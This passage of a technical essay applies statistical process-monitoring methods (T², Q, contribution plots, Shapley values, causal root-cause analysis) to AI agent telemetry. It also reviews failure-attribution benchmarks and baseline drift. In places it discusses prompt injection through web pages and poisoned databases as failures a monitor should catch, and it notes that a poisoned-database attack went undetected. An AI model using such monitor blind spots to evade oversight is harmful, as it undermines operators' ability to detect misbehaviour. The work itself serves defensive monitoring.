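The same process fault also appeared in a T² statistic. Ordinary contributions to T² never identified the right variable, even with a shift of 10, and RBCs did so in only 65.6% of cases. A "sufficiently large" fault can therefore be much larger than the fault needed to raise an alarm. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is hard to say which method is better for modest faults.

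### A common form for the methods

By this time, there were many contribution formulas, introduced for different reasons and often under different names. Alcala and Qin (2011), in *Analysis and generalization of fault diagnosis methods for process monitoring*, showed that five existing methods were special cases of three general ones. The comparison is possible because Q, T² and the combined index can all be written as **x**ᵀ**Mx**, with a different matrix **M** for each statistic. Three formulas cover the methods discussed here:

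$$\text{complete}_j=\bigl[(\mathbf{M}^{1/2}\mathbf{x})_j\bigr]^2,\qquad \text{partial}_j=x_j\,(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x})_j,\qquad \text{RBC}_j=\frac{\bigl[(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{x})_j\bigr]^2}{M_{jj}}$$

**M**^{1/2} is the symmetric matrix that gives **M** when multiplied by itself. For Q, **M** is **R**, the complete decomposition consists of the squared residuals, and the partial decomposition multiplies each variable's value by its residual. For the full T², the partial decomposition equals the Shapley value with absent variables set to their means, and the RBC equals the fall in T² when the variable is removed. Several methods that researchers developed separately for T² and Q are therefore the same calculations with different matrices.

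The table applies the three formulas to Q. The contributions appear in the order of the variables.

| Session and departure | Complete | Partial | RBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 4, 1): tokens too high | 1, 4, 1 | −1, 8, −1 | 1.5, 6, 1.5 |
| (3, 0, 3): part of the token count lost | 1, 4, 1 | 3, 0, 3 | 1.5, 6, 1.5 |
| (4, 1, 4): calls and duration too high | 1, 4, 1 | 4, −2, 4 | 1.5, 6, 1.5 |
| (10, 0, 0) with unequal loadings: first feature too high | 3.6, 13.0, 2.4 | 19.0, 0, 0 | 19.0, 15.4, 2.5 |

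The second and third sessions have identical residuals because they differ by (1, 1, 1), which the model reproduces perfectly. Complete decomposition and RBC use only the residuals, so they give both sessions the same results. Partial decomposition gives them different results because it also uses each variable's distance from its mean. This helps when healthy variables are close to average, as in the last two rows, but misleads when the faulty variable is close to average in a large session, as in the second session.

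### When the original measurements work better

Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues (2013), in *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control*, find that smearing is unavoidable in all three formulas. Each formula contains a weighted sum of all the variables, so a fault in one variable can affect the contributions of the rest. The weights depend on the number of retained components. Keeping two components instead of one in the running example would leave a single residual direction, so all variables with a nonzero residual loading would have equal RBCs. They also argue that smearing tends to increase between correlated variables, because these have similar loadings. In agent telemetry, the variables that receive a smeared contribution are therefore likely to also seem plausible as causes.

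They then ran a simulation similar to Alcala and Qin's, with six variables and three hidden factors. For each fault size, they generated 3,000 observations with a fault in one variable and another 3,000 with faults of the same size and direction in two variables. For comparison, they also ranked the variables by how many standard deviations each was from its own mean, without using the component model.

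For small faults in a single variable, partial decomposition and RBC applied to Q were more accurate than this simple ranking, and RBC was the most accurate. As the faults grew, all three approached 100% correct, while complete decomposition remained less accurate. For two simultaneous faults, the simple ranking did better overall than any of the contribution methods. Partial decomposition was the best of those methods, probably because it uses the original values most directly. Complete decomposition of Q identified the faulty pair in at most 7% of cases. Diagnosis was generally less accurate when the model had too few or too many components.

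Van den Kerkhof and colleagues recommend using contributions only when the components have a clear physical meaning. Otherwise, they advise detecting the fault with the multivariate statistic, then checking each variable's distance from its mean. When the components do have a clear meaning, they suggest looking at the scores, which can point to an unusual process rather than an unusual variable. In the running example, an investigator could report that (1, 4, 1) had abnormal proportions and a fairly ordinary size, without yet naming a variable.

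Their advice about single variables is harder to apply to agents. It works at (1, 4, 1) and (4, 1, 4), but at (3, 0, 3) it points to calls and duration, because the missing tokens leave the token count at its mean. At (1, −1, 1), it gives no ranking because the three variables are equally far from their means. A separate baseline for each type of task would make the missing tokens easier to see, because sessions of the same type usually differ less in size. Showing the original values beside the RBCs is still useful, since the two rankings fail in different situations and a disagreement between them is a reason to check for several faults.

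### Shapley values for reconstruction errors

Shapley values can divide Q as well as T². Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, uses the version with conditional expectations, because setting absent variables independently makes little sense when the model depends on their correlations. For each set of present variables, he calculates the expected reconstruction error given their values. (He also divides the error by the number of features, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

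The calculation uses a probabilistic form of principal component analysis, in which every feature is a weighted sum of the components plus independent noise, with the same noise variance for every feature. This model gives a covariance matrix for all the features, from which the mean and covariance of the absent features can be calculated using standard formulas for the normal distribution. Takeishi considered refitting the model for every set of features, but that would require many models and a way to choose the number of components for each. He averages over a random sample of feature orders rather than all possible orders.

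With the example's exact covariances, the conditional Shapley values for Q at (1, 4, 1) are 1.0, 3.5 and 1.0. They add up to 5.6 instead of 6 because an average healthy session has a Q of 0.4. Tokens account for 63% of the total, slightly less than the 67% in the ordinary contribution plot. In the example with unequal loadings, the values are 9.7, 7.9 and 1.4 if the normal residuals are negligible compared with the shift. This corrects the ranking by putting the first feature first, as RBC does, but smearing still gives the healthy second feature a large share.

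Takeishi tested the method on data about cars and trucks sold in 2004, with 11 features such as price, weight and engine size. After excluding vehicles with missing values, he fitted an eight-component model to 300 vehicles and used the other 87 for testing. In each trial, he replaced one feature of one test vehicle with the highest value of that feature in the test set. Doing this for every feature of every test vehicle gave 957 trials, and he ran another 957 with the lowest values.

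| Method | Maximum: ranked first | Maximum: in top three | Minimum: ranked first | Minimum: in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared residuals | 31.6% | 60.5% | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Conditional Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% | 48.4% | 71.0% |

The Shapley values were clearly better, but they still ranked the wrong feature first in more than half of the trials. In one case, Takeishi changed a vehicle's weight and found the largest squared residual in its engine size. Heavy smearing is expected in this model because it retains eight of eleven components. The average diagonal entry of **R** is therefore 3/11, so squared residuals assign an altered feature, on average, only about 27% of the Q that its alteration produces.

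Some of the faults in the trials are very small, because replacing a vehicle's value with the maximum hardly changes a vehicle already close to it and doesn't change the vehicle that holds it. Takeishi also scored the trials without requiring the altered vehicle to cross an alarm limit. The percentages might therefore be higher for alarms that a monitor would raise.

He also applied both methods to ten public anomaly-detection datasets, where he didn't know which features had caused the anomalies. The median correlation between a feature's squared residual and its Shapley value ranged from 0.76 to 0.98 across the datasets, so squared residuals, which take less computation, would often give a similar explanation. But agreement between the two doesn't show that either is right, because both can assign a large contribution to the same healthy feature.

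The comparison also leaves out RBC, which requires only one division per feature once the residuals are known. RBC would probably have corrected some of the same errors, since part of the problem with squared residuals is that the diagonal entries of **R** differ. Takeishi's results are therefore good evidence against ranking features by squared residuals, but they don't show that Shapley values are worth the extra computation.

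## Getting from high contributions to a cause

Some alarms have no single most responsible variable under any method of dividing the statistic. Suppose the agent in the running example finishes a session at (1.5, −1.5, 0), with more tool calls than usual, fewer tokens and an average duration. T² is 22.5, about twice the limit of 11.3, although no variable is more than 1.5 standard deviations from its mean. Removing either calls or tokens lowers T² by 16.25, while removing duration leaves it unchanged.

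As with the two near-duplicate features earlier, we can tell from the data that the relation between calls and tokens broke, but not which of the two is responsible. The agent may have made too many calls for a session of this size or written too little, or the recorder may have lost some of the tokens. Changing calls to −0.67 brings T² down to 6.25, and so does changing tokens to 0.67. A better formula wouldn't help, because calls and tokens are in exactly mirrored positions.

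Another measurement can show whether calls or tokens are the more likely cause. If duration had been 1 instead of 0, removing tokens would lower T² by 23.6 and removing calls by only 10.3, since a high number of calls is consistent with a long session. This works only if the fault hasn't affected duration too. An investigator can also recount the tool spans or compare the session with others of the same task type. Until one of these checks identifies the cause, the incident report should say that calls and tokens were out of proportion to each other.

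### Faults in several variables

Replacing one variable at a time can also mislead when two have departed. At (4, 1, 4), where a fault had added three standard deviations to both calls and duration, the reconstruction-based contributions to Q ranked tokens first. The natural extension is to replace a whole set of variables, A, with the values that make T² smallest. What remains is the T² of the other variables, and the fall is

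$$T^2-T^2_{\text{without }A}=\mathbf{g}_A^{\top}\,(\boldsymbol{\Omega}_{AA})^{-1}\,\mathbf{g}_A$$

where **Ω** is the inverse covariance matrix, **g** is **Ω** times the session's deviations, and the subscripts pick out the entries for the set. With one variable in the set, this is the earlier formula for removing a variable.

| Variables replaced at (4, 1, 4) | T² that remains | 99% limit for the remaining variables |
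|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4 | 11.3 |
| Calls, or duration | 29.4 | 9.2 |
| Tokens | 17.8 | 9.2 |
| Tokens and one other | 16.0 | 6.6 |
| Calls and duration | 1.0 | 6.6 |

Only replacing the pair that departed brings T² below its limit. Q could not have identified this pair, because the model discards two components and replacing any two of the three variables brings Q to zero. T² distinguishes the pairs because it also penalizes size. Restoring the tokens would leave a session at (4, 4, 4), which is rare in the baseline. If the agent really had done an exceptionally large task, this penalty would lead to the wrong answer.

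Searching all sets soon takes a lot of computation, since twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. The search also needs a stopping rule, because adding variables to a set never raises the T² that remains. A search that adds one variable at a time takes less computation, but at (4, 1, 4) it would select tokens first and never reach the right pair.

Sparse selection puts a price on each departure. *Large Multistream Data Analytics for Monitoring and Diagnostics in Manufacturing Systems* (2018) describes how Wang and Jiang (2009) and Zou and Qiu (2009) identify the altered variables by optimizing a penalized likelihood. For a single session with a known baseline, one version is to find the shift **f** that minimizes

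$$(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{f})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\mathbf{f})+\lambda\sum_{j}|f_j|$$

Here **z** holds the session's deviations from the baseline mean. The first part is the T² that remains after subtracting the shift, and the second penalizes the size of the shift. This kind of penalty, known as the lasso, sets many entries of **f** to exactly zero, and the nonzero entries mark the suspected variables.

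The variables selected depend on λ. At (4, 1, 4), any λ above 17.7 selects nothing, and values between 8.0 and 17.7 select only tokens, the one healthy variable. Values between 3.3 and 8.0 select all three variables, and values between about 0.8 and 3.3 correctly select calls and duration. With λ = 2, the method estimates both shifts at 2.7, slightly below the true value of 3, because the penalty also shrinks the estimates.

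Zou, Jiang and Tsung (2011) therefore choose the penalty with the Bayesian information criterion, which balances fit against the number of variables selected. They also use the adaptive lasso, which penalizes variables less if they already appear to have shifted a lot.

Sparsity doesn't remove smearing entirely. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) reports a simulation with 15 process variables, one of which had a bias of −1.5. The conventional reconstruction-based method found the faulty variable but also gave high contributions to four healthy ones. Adding prior knowledge of the process structure to the method improved accuracy significantly.

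### Contributions of groups

Agent telemetry features fall into obvious groups because many of them describe the same activity. *LumiMAS* computes 35 features for each agent's execution, and ten of them are token counts or a ratio of token counts. Total tokens, for example, are the sum of input and output tokens. An analyst can therefore judge whether token use as a whole was abnormal, but there is often no point in asking which of the ten features caused an alarm.

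The formula for sets gives that answer directly. In the earlier example, two features had a correlation of 0.99 and were both three standard deviations high. Removing either one lowered T² by only 0.05, but removing both lowers it by 9.0, to zero. Larger groups produce larger falls by chance, so the limit must depend on the group's size. In healthy sessions with a known baseline, the fall follows a chi-square distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the group has variables.

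When absent variables are set to their means, the Shapley value of a group is the sum of its members' contributions. This doesn't hold if conditional expectations are used instead, so software has to recalculate the values with each group as a single player. The operator should choose the groups before the alarm, because someone who tries many groupings afterwards will probably find one that points to whatever they already suspected.

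### Using the causal order

The terms of a Mason-Young-Tracy decomposition depend on the order in which the variables enter, and statistics alone gives no reason to prefer one order. Knowledge of causes does. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (2019) starts from the fact that, in a causal diagram without loops, the joint probability is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of that variable given its direct causes, or parents. For normally distributed variables with linear relations, T² splits in the same way:

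$$T^2=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{\bigl(x_j-\hat{x}_{j\cdot\text{parents}}\bigr)^2}{s_{j\cdot\text{parents}}^2}$$

Each term measures whether a variable responded normally to its own causes.

In a different agent, tool calls bring in text that the agent has to discuss, and writing takes time. Calls therefore cause tokens, and tokens cause duration. Every variable is standardized, and each causal link has a coefficient of 0.9. In a session at (4, 3.6, 3.24), the number of calls is extreme, but tokens are exactly 0.9 times calls and duration is exactly 0.9 times tokens. The session's T² is 16.

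| Order | Calls | Tokens | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: calls, tokens, duration | 16.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse: duration, tokens, calls | 3.0 | 2.5 | 10.5 |

Both rows add up to T², but the reverse order assigns most of the alarm to the last effect. The closed-form Shapley value also gives 16, 0 and 0 without using the order, but only because calls alone departed. Suppose instead that a slightly busy session gained three standard deviations of extra writing, which lengthened it, giving (1, 3.9, 3.51). The causal terms are then 1.0, 47.4 and 0, while the closed form gives −13.2, 61.6 and 0.

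The causal terms can also help distinguish real behaviour from a recording error. If the recorder had merely overcounted the tokens, the session would not have taken longer, and the record would be (1, 3.9, 0.81). The terms would then be 1.0, 47.4 and 38.4. Two links would appear broken, because there would be too many tokens for the calls and too little time for the tokens. An investigator who sees two high terms like these should check the counter that both terms use.

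*Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers* (Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues, 2022) explains the outlier score of one chosen variable instead of T². The method writes each variable as a function of its parents and its own noise term, then uses Shapley values to divide the chosen variable's score among the noise terms. In the chain, it would trace the long duration at (4, 3.6, 3.24) back to calls, since only calls had unusual noise. The paper tests the method in simulations and on extreme river flows.

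Budhathoki and colleagues' method requires the causal diagram and the function for each link. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) note in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* that the fitted functions are least reliable for anomalies, the cases the method is meant to explain, because anomalies lie in regions with hardly any data. The method also assumes that the links still work. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) relaxes this assumption by treating changed links as possible causes. An agent that compensates for a fault may also change the links.

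A cruder rule that needs less knowledge is to suspect the most extreme variable first. In the published version of that work on missing structural knowledge, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) prove that a small anomaly is unlikely to cause a larger one if the causal diagram is a polytree, meaning that at most one path connects any two variables, ignoring the arrows' directions. *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using information theory. In the chain, the standardized values fall from 4 to 3.6 to 3.24, so the rule selects the variable with the value of 4.

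### Loops and unrecorded causes

An agent's session totals rarely form a simple causal chain. A tool result leads the agent to write, what it writes leads to another tool call, and the totals add up all of these steps, so each total is partly a cause and partly an effect of the others. Schkoda and Janzing (2026), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs*, show that a strong disturbance in a linear system with loops can still be traced to a short list of possible root causes, even if the causal graph is unknown. The list contains the true root causes and any of their parents that share a loop with them, so calls and tokens could easily both remain on it. The method also requires the disturbance to spread according to the system's normal relations.

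Timestamps put individual steps in order, so splitting the totals by step can separate such loops into ordered steps. But timestamps can't reveal an unrecorded cause, which is a problem in the running example. A causal chain with tokens in the middle and coefficients of 0.8 would give calls and duration a correlation of 0.64, but in the example every pair has a correlation of 0.8. That pattern fits a common cause that the monitor leaves out, the number of steps, in which case no ordering of calls, tokens and duration is causal.

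Recording the common cause can help a lot. Suppose the number of steps explains 80% of the variance of each total, and the session at (1, 4, 1) had a step count that predicts a value of 1 for all three. The causal terms are then 1.25 for steps, 45 for tokens, and 0 for calls and duration. The smearing onto the two healthy totals disappears because the monitor no longer estimates the session's size from them.

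A harder task can still produce large terms when the agent is working normally. It raises the number of steps and, through them, every other variable, so the largest term would belong to steps. It may also make the agent write more at each step, which would produce a large token term. A separate baseline for difficult tasks would remove both effects, if the operator can recognize such tasks from the request. A large term for a variable with no recorded parents means only that the explanation lies outside the diagram.

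Process engineers have long used knowledge of the plant to trace high contributions to a cause. In *Root cause analysis in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, He, Chen and Yang observe that conventional contribution analysis isolates only the effects of a fault, so they combine it with a directed graph of the process. In *Root-KGD*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2024) use a graph that connects variables to the devices they measure. Their algorithm simulates a fault at each device or variable in turn, weakens it as it spreads along the connections, and ranks the candidates by how well the resulting pattern matches the observed reconstruction-based contributions. A similar graph for an agent could connect its features to the tools, models and other agents that affect them.

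### From a named variable to the trace

An investigator who has a named variable, or a short list, can turn to the trace. If the variable is a total, it is a sum over steps, and its excess splits exactly:

$$\text{excess}=\sum_{t}\bigl(\text{value at step }t-\text{expected value at step }t\bigr)$$

Suppose that sessions of this task average 6,000 output tokens with a standard deviation of 2,000. The session at (1, 4, 1) then produced 14,000 tokens, whereas a slightly busy one would have produced 8,000. The trace contains twelve model calls, and 8,000 tokens would be about 667 per call. Ten of the calls produced 6,600 tokens in total, which is close to that rate. The other two produced 3,900 and 3,500, and account for the whole excess.

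An excess concentrated in two calls suggests that something happened at that point in the run. If each of the twelve calls had produced about 1,170 tokens, a change in the model, the instructions or the task would be a more likely cause.

The investigator should next compare the flagged session with normal sessions of the same task. Steps should be matched by what the agent was doing, because step numbers stop lining up once one run takes a detour. Tool names are a better guide than arguments, which varied more between healthy runs in Yagubyan's experiment. The investigator should also check the comparison sessions. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a reference set of successful runs must be verified and can become outdated as agents and tasks change.

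This comparison should lead to a hypothesis the investigator can test. The four causes suggested earlier for (1, 4, 1) would leave different traces.

| Hypothesis | What the trace should show | A check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent restates its plan at every step | Similar text and extra tokens in every call | Rerun with an instruction not to restate the plan |
| The user asked for a long report | Most of the excess in the final answer | Compare with other requests for long reports |
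| A developer switched to a wordier model | Extra tokens in every call and in other recent sessions | Rerun the task on the previous model |
| A web page carried hidden instructions | Excess that begins just after the agent reads the page | Rerun in a sandbox with the page removed |

An agent's behavior varies between runs, so a single rerun is weak evidence. The investigator should run both the original and the altered version several times and compare how often the excess appears in each.

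The evidence needed to identify a cause may also be missing. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. They distinguish runtime metadata, such as token counts and delays, from the inputs and results of each operation, the agent's stated reasoning, and its permissions. A T² monitor can work with the metadata alone, but testing the hypothesis about hidden instructions requires the text of the page. An operator who doesn't archive such text for every session could keep it briefly and preserve it when an alarm occurs.

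### How LumiMAS explains its alarms

*LumiMAS* automates much of this process for systems in which several agents work together. Its detection layer has three neural networks that learn to reproduce normal runs. One uses the 35 performance features, another uses numerical representations of the text that the language models write, and the third combines the compressed outputs of the other two. The researchers used seven applications with three or five agents each, including two they designed to expose hallucination and bias, and recorded more than 2,000 normal runs of each. The test sets contained 200 runs, half of them with failures.

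| Failure, with GPT-4o mini as the agents' model | Accuracy, performance features | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.755 | 0.716 | 0.765 |
| Bias | 0.586 | 0.612 | 0.664 |
| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 0.713 | 0.815 | 0.802 |
| Malicious instructions on a web page | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.941 |
| Poisoned database | 0.523 | 0.715 | 0.477 |

Averaged over these failures, the combined detector had an accuracy of 0.750 and took 0.057 seconds per decision, compared with 8.4 seconds for the fastest language-model judge. It raised false alarms in 26.7% of normal runs. For the poisoned database, it did no better than chance, because the attack changed what the agents read much more than how they ran.

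The explanation layer consists of two more language-model agents. One reads the log and classifies the run as normal or as one of five kinds of failure. The other uses this classification and the log to name the agent that introduced the problem and describe how the problem spread. Neither receives the reconstruction errors that triggered the alarm. Their explanation is therefore a separate assessment of the run, not an account of the detector's calculation. It could be correct even if the detector raised the alarm for an irrelevant reason.

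The classifier reduced the false-positive rate by about 60% on average and correctly identified 78% of the biased runs. It often mistook attacks for hallucinations, which is serious because attacks call for a security response. The root-cause agent did better than language-model judges on attacks and slightly worse on hallucination and bias. The explanations averaged 7.5 out of 10 on an automated scoring rule for identifying the failure pattern, citing evidence and being complete. These scores don't establish the cause, since nobody reran the systems with the supposed cause removed.

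### Locating the failing agent and step

Other researchers test the search for the source separately from the alarm. The accuracy figures that Dubey cites for finding the responsible agent and step come from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labelled the decisive error in each run, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took 84 hours in total, and the experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels.

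GPT-4o named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. When it instead read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it saw, it named the right step 14.2% of the time. Both figures are averages over two kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the task. On the same average, random guessing would find the right step about 11.6% of the time, so 14.2% was barely better than chance. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps fell almost to zero.

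Two of the results are more encouraging for an investigator. On the longer logs, reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the decisive error 43% of the time, which narrows the search. All three methods tested also correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures overall, although their individual answers were unreliable. A team with many similar alarms can therefore learn something from the pattern across them, even if it can't trust any single answer.

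Accuracy has risen considerably since then. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct which steps used information from which earlier steps. They trace the failure backwards, look separately for loops in which the agents made no progress, and keep at most four candidate errors. A language model then judges, without rerunning the task, whether correcting each candidate would have made the run succeed. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead give the logs to newer models with a simple prompt.

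| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
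| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

(The rows for Zhang and colleagues are for runs without the correct answer.) Newer models with a simple prompt now do about as well as an elaborate method built on GPT-4o. The comparison is rough, because the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report imply only 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8's 39.3% means it named the correct step in 11 of the 28 long logs, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 58%. Even the best methods name the wrong step in most long runs.

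Zheng and colleagues also found that the internal activations of small open models contain more information about the failing step than the models' answers do. They trained a simple linear classifier on these activations to score each step. On the short logs, the classifier for a seven-billion-parameter model found the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time. This method requires labelled failures and access to the model's internals.

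High accuracy at identifying the step where a run failed can also be misleading. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) studies runs in which the agent failed by leaving something out. In one set of retail tasks, always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. GPT-4o did worse than this rule because it tended to choose an early root cause, while the labels marked the point where the agent gave up. Both can be reasonable answers to "where did it go wrong?", so an investigator needs to know which one a tool gives.

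These tests all start from a run that is known to have failed, but an investigator with a high T² doesn't yet know whether the run failed. An alarm's contributions could still make the search easier. When Zhang and colleagues first identified a suspect agent and then examined only that agent's steps, step-level accuracy on the long logs rose from 7.9% to 12.3%. The variable with the largest contribution might help in the same way, by directing the language model first to the two calls that produced the extra tokens. But if smearing has put the wrong variable first, the model will start with the wrong steps.

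## Explaining alarms when the agent or its baseline changes

The methods described so far assume that the baseline is still valid, but agents change often. Providers replace models, developers edit prompts, users bring new kinds of work, and an agent with memory acts on what it stored in earlier sessions. An investigator can then draw the wrong conclusion even when a method divides T² correctly among the variables, because part of the session's distance from the baseline only reflects that the baseline is out of date.

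### Four kinds of change

| Change | Sessions it affects | How an investigator can isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| New model or prompt | Every session after the release | Run the same tasks on both versions |
| New mix of tasks | None, if compared with sessions of the same type | Compare averages within each type |
| Learning through memory | More and more sessions as the memory grows | Run the same tasks with the old and the new memory |
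| Compensation within a session | Only sessions in which something failed | Read the steps before the agent changed course |

The usual machine-learning terms cover only part of this table. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and desired outputs changes. A new mix of tasks is data drift, but a new model is neither, since the users' requests and the right answers may stay the same.

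### A release that shifts every session

Suppose a new model version raises the token count of every session in the running example by two standard deviations and changes nothing else. An average session is then at (0, 2, 0), with a T² of 13.8, above the limit of 11.3, and about 74% of sessions raise an alarm. All the methods attribute the average session's alarm to the token count. Removing that variable brings T² to zero, and its Shapley value, with absent variables set to their means, is the full 13.8.

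This explanation is faithful to the departure, because the token count did leave its normal range. It leaves out the release, which isn't one of the monitor's variables. An investigator who assumes the alarm is about one session may search that session's trace for the step where the agent began to write too much, but find slightly more text in every step.

Testing several sessions together makes a release easier to recognize. For the average of n sessions, the statistic is

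$$T^2_{\text{average}}=n\,(\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}(\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

and the limit stays at 11.3. If the average of ten sessions is (0, 2, 0), the statistic is 138. One faulty session at (1, 4, 1) among nine average ones gives only 3.5.

An outdated baseline also distorts the explanation of real faults. Suppose that after the release, a fault adds three standard deviations of tool calls to an average session, which puts the session at (3, 2, 0). The table shows how much removing each variable lowers T².

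| Baseline | T² | Calls | Tokens | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From before the release | 26.5 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Centred on the new version | 31.2 | 31.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

With the old baseline, duration ranks first, although neither the release nor the fault changed it. An average duration looks too short for a session with so many calls and so many tokens. With the new baseline, calls account for the whole alarm. (Dubey's monitor, which raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs after a change of model, shows how far this can go.)

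An operator may not know that an update was released. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers update a model's weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure without changing the address that applications send requests to. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) adds that such updates can change the order in which a model calls its tools, and that monitoring systems seldom record changes to prompt templates. The model name in the telemetry can therefore match the baseline even after the model has changed.

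### Separating a changed agent from changed tasks

When average token use rises, the agent may be writing more or the users may be asking for longer work. If the operator has assigned each session a task type, the change in the average splits exactly. Let w be the share of sessions of each type and m their average, with a prime for the later period:

$$\bar{m}'-\bar{m}=\sum_k (w_k'-w_k)\,m_k+\sum_k w_k'\,(m_k'-m_k)$$

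The first sum is the effect of the new mix, and the second is the effect of changes within types. Suppose short tasks average 4,000 output tokens and long ones 12,000, and the share of long tasks rises from a quarter to a half. The overall average rises from 6,000 to 8,000 with no change in the agent. If a release also adds 10% to the tokens in every session, the average reaches 8,800. The new mix accounts for 2,000 tokens of the increase and the release for 800. The split is reliable only if the task types capture the relevant differences between tasks. For example, if long tasks have also become harder, the formula counts the extra tokens as a change within the type, and an investigator could wrongly blame the agent.

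Running a fixed set of tasks avoids this difficulty, because a lasting change in the results can't come from a new mix of tasks. *PRISM* (2026), a system for testing the prompts of business chatbots, runs its full test suite against the deployed prompt every day to detect changes in the model's behaviour within 24 hours.

Comparing versions task by task also takes fewer runs. If differences between tasks account for 80% of the variance in tokens, the difference between two versions on the same task has a standard deviation of 0.63, in units of the overall standard deviation of tokens. The average difference over ten tasks then has a standard error of 0.2, compared with 0.45 for ten sessions of the old version and ten of the new on unrelated tasks.

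*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simpler comparison for outcomes that fall into categories, such as answering, declining or passing the request to a person:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\bigl[g_t(x)\neq g_{t+1}(x)\bigr]$$

Here g is the outcome that a version chooses for request x. If 12 of 200 test requests have a different outcome after an update, D is 6%. The comparison identifies which 12 requests to inspect, though the update may have improved those answers. As *RADE* acknowledges, D misses changes in an answer's content when the category stays the same. It would also miss the release in the running example if the agent reached the same outcomes with more tokens, so an operator should also compare telemetry from the same test runs.

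For an agent with a memory, the operator can run the suite twice, once with the current memory and once with a copy saved when the baseline was fitted. A difference between the two results comes from the memory, and a difference between the saved-memory result and the original result comes from the model, the prompt or the tools. Both comparisons need repeated runs. The suite also uses tokens every day. It contains only tasks that someone thought of, so *RADE* recommends adding a fresh set of requests at each update.

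### When the agent works around a fault

An agent can also change strategy within a single session. Suppose its search tool starts to fail. After two errors in its first ten calls, the agent abandons the tool and opens likely pages one at a time. It makes thirty more calls without an error and finishes the task. The error rate was 20% when the agent changed strategy, but it is 5% by the end, which we assume is normal for this agent. Without the change, the session would have been at (1, 1, 1). The change added three standard deviations to both calls and duration, so the monitor records (4, 1, 4), with a T² of 40.4.

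When absent variables are set to their means, the Shapley values are 24.6 for calls, −8.8 for tokens and 24.6 for duration. If the monitor included the error rate, this method would assign it zero, because the error rate ended the session at its mean. The explanation is correct that calls and duration departed from their means, but those changes reflect the agent's response to the problem. The error rate is the measurement closest to the problem, and it looks normal.

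Process engineers have the same difficulty in plants with feedback control. A controller measures one variable, such as a reactor's temperature, and adjusts another, such as the position of a cooling valve, to hold the first at its target. If the cooling water gets warmer, the controller opens the valve further. The reactor's temperature returns to normal, but the valve stays unusually far open.

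Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, describe how feedback transfers a fault's signature from the measured output to the controller's effort. They simulated the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant, ten times in each of three conditions. When the reactor's cooling-water temperature changed, the controller compensated by moving the cooling valve to a new steady position. When the plant lost one of its feeds, reactor pressure and valve position each stayed within their normal 95% bands, and the T² values overlapped with those of healthy runs. A joint test of how three variables responded to small adjustments separated these faulty runs from the healthy ones, with an adjusted p-value below 0.0001. The test showed no difference for the cooling-water fault, because the plant still responded to adjustments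 as before. Testing the relations between variables therefore doesn't replace checking the valve's position.

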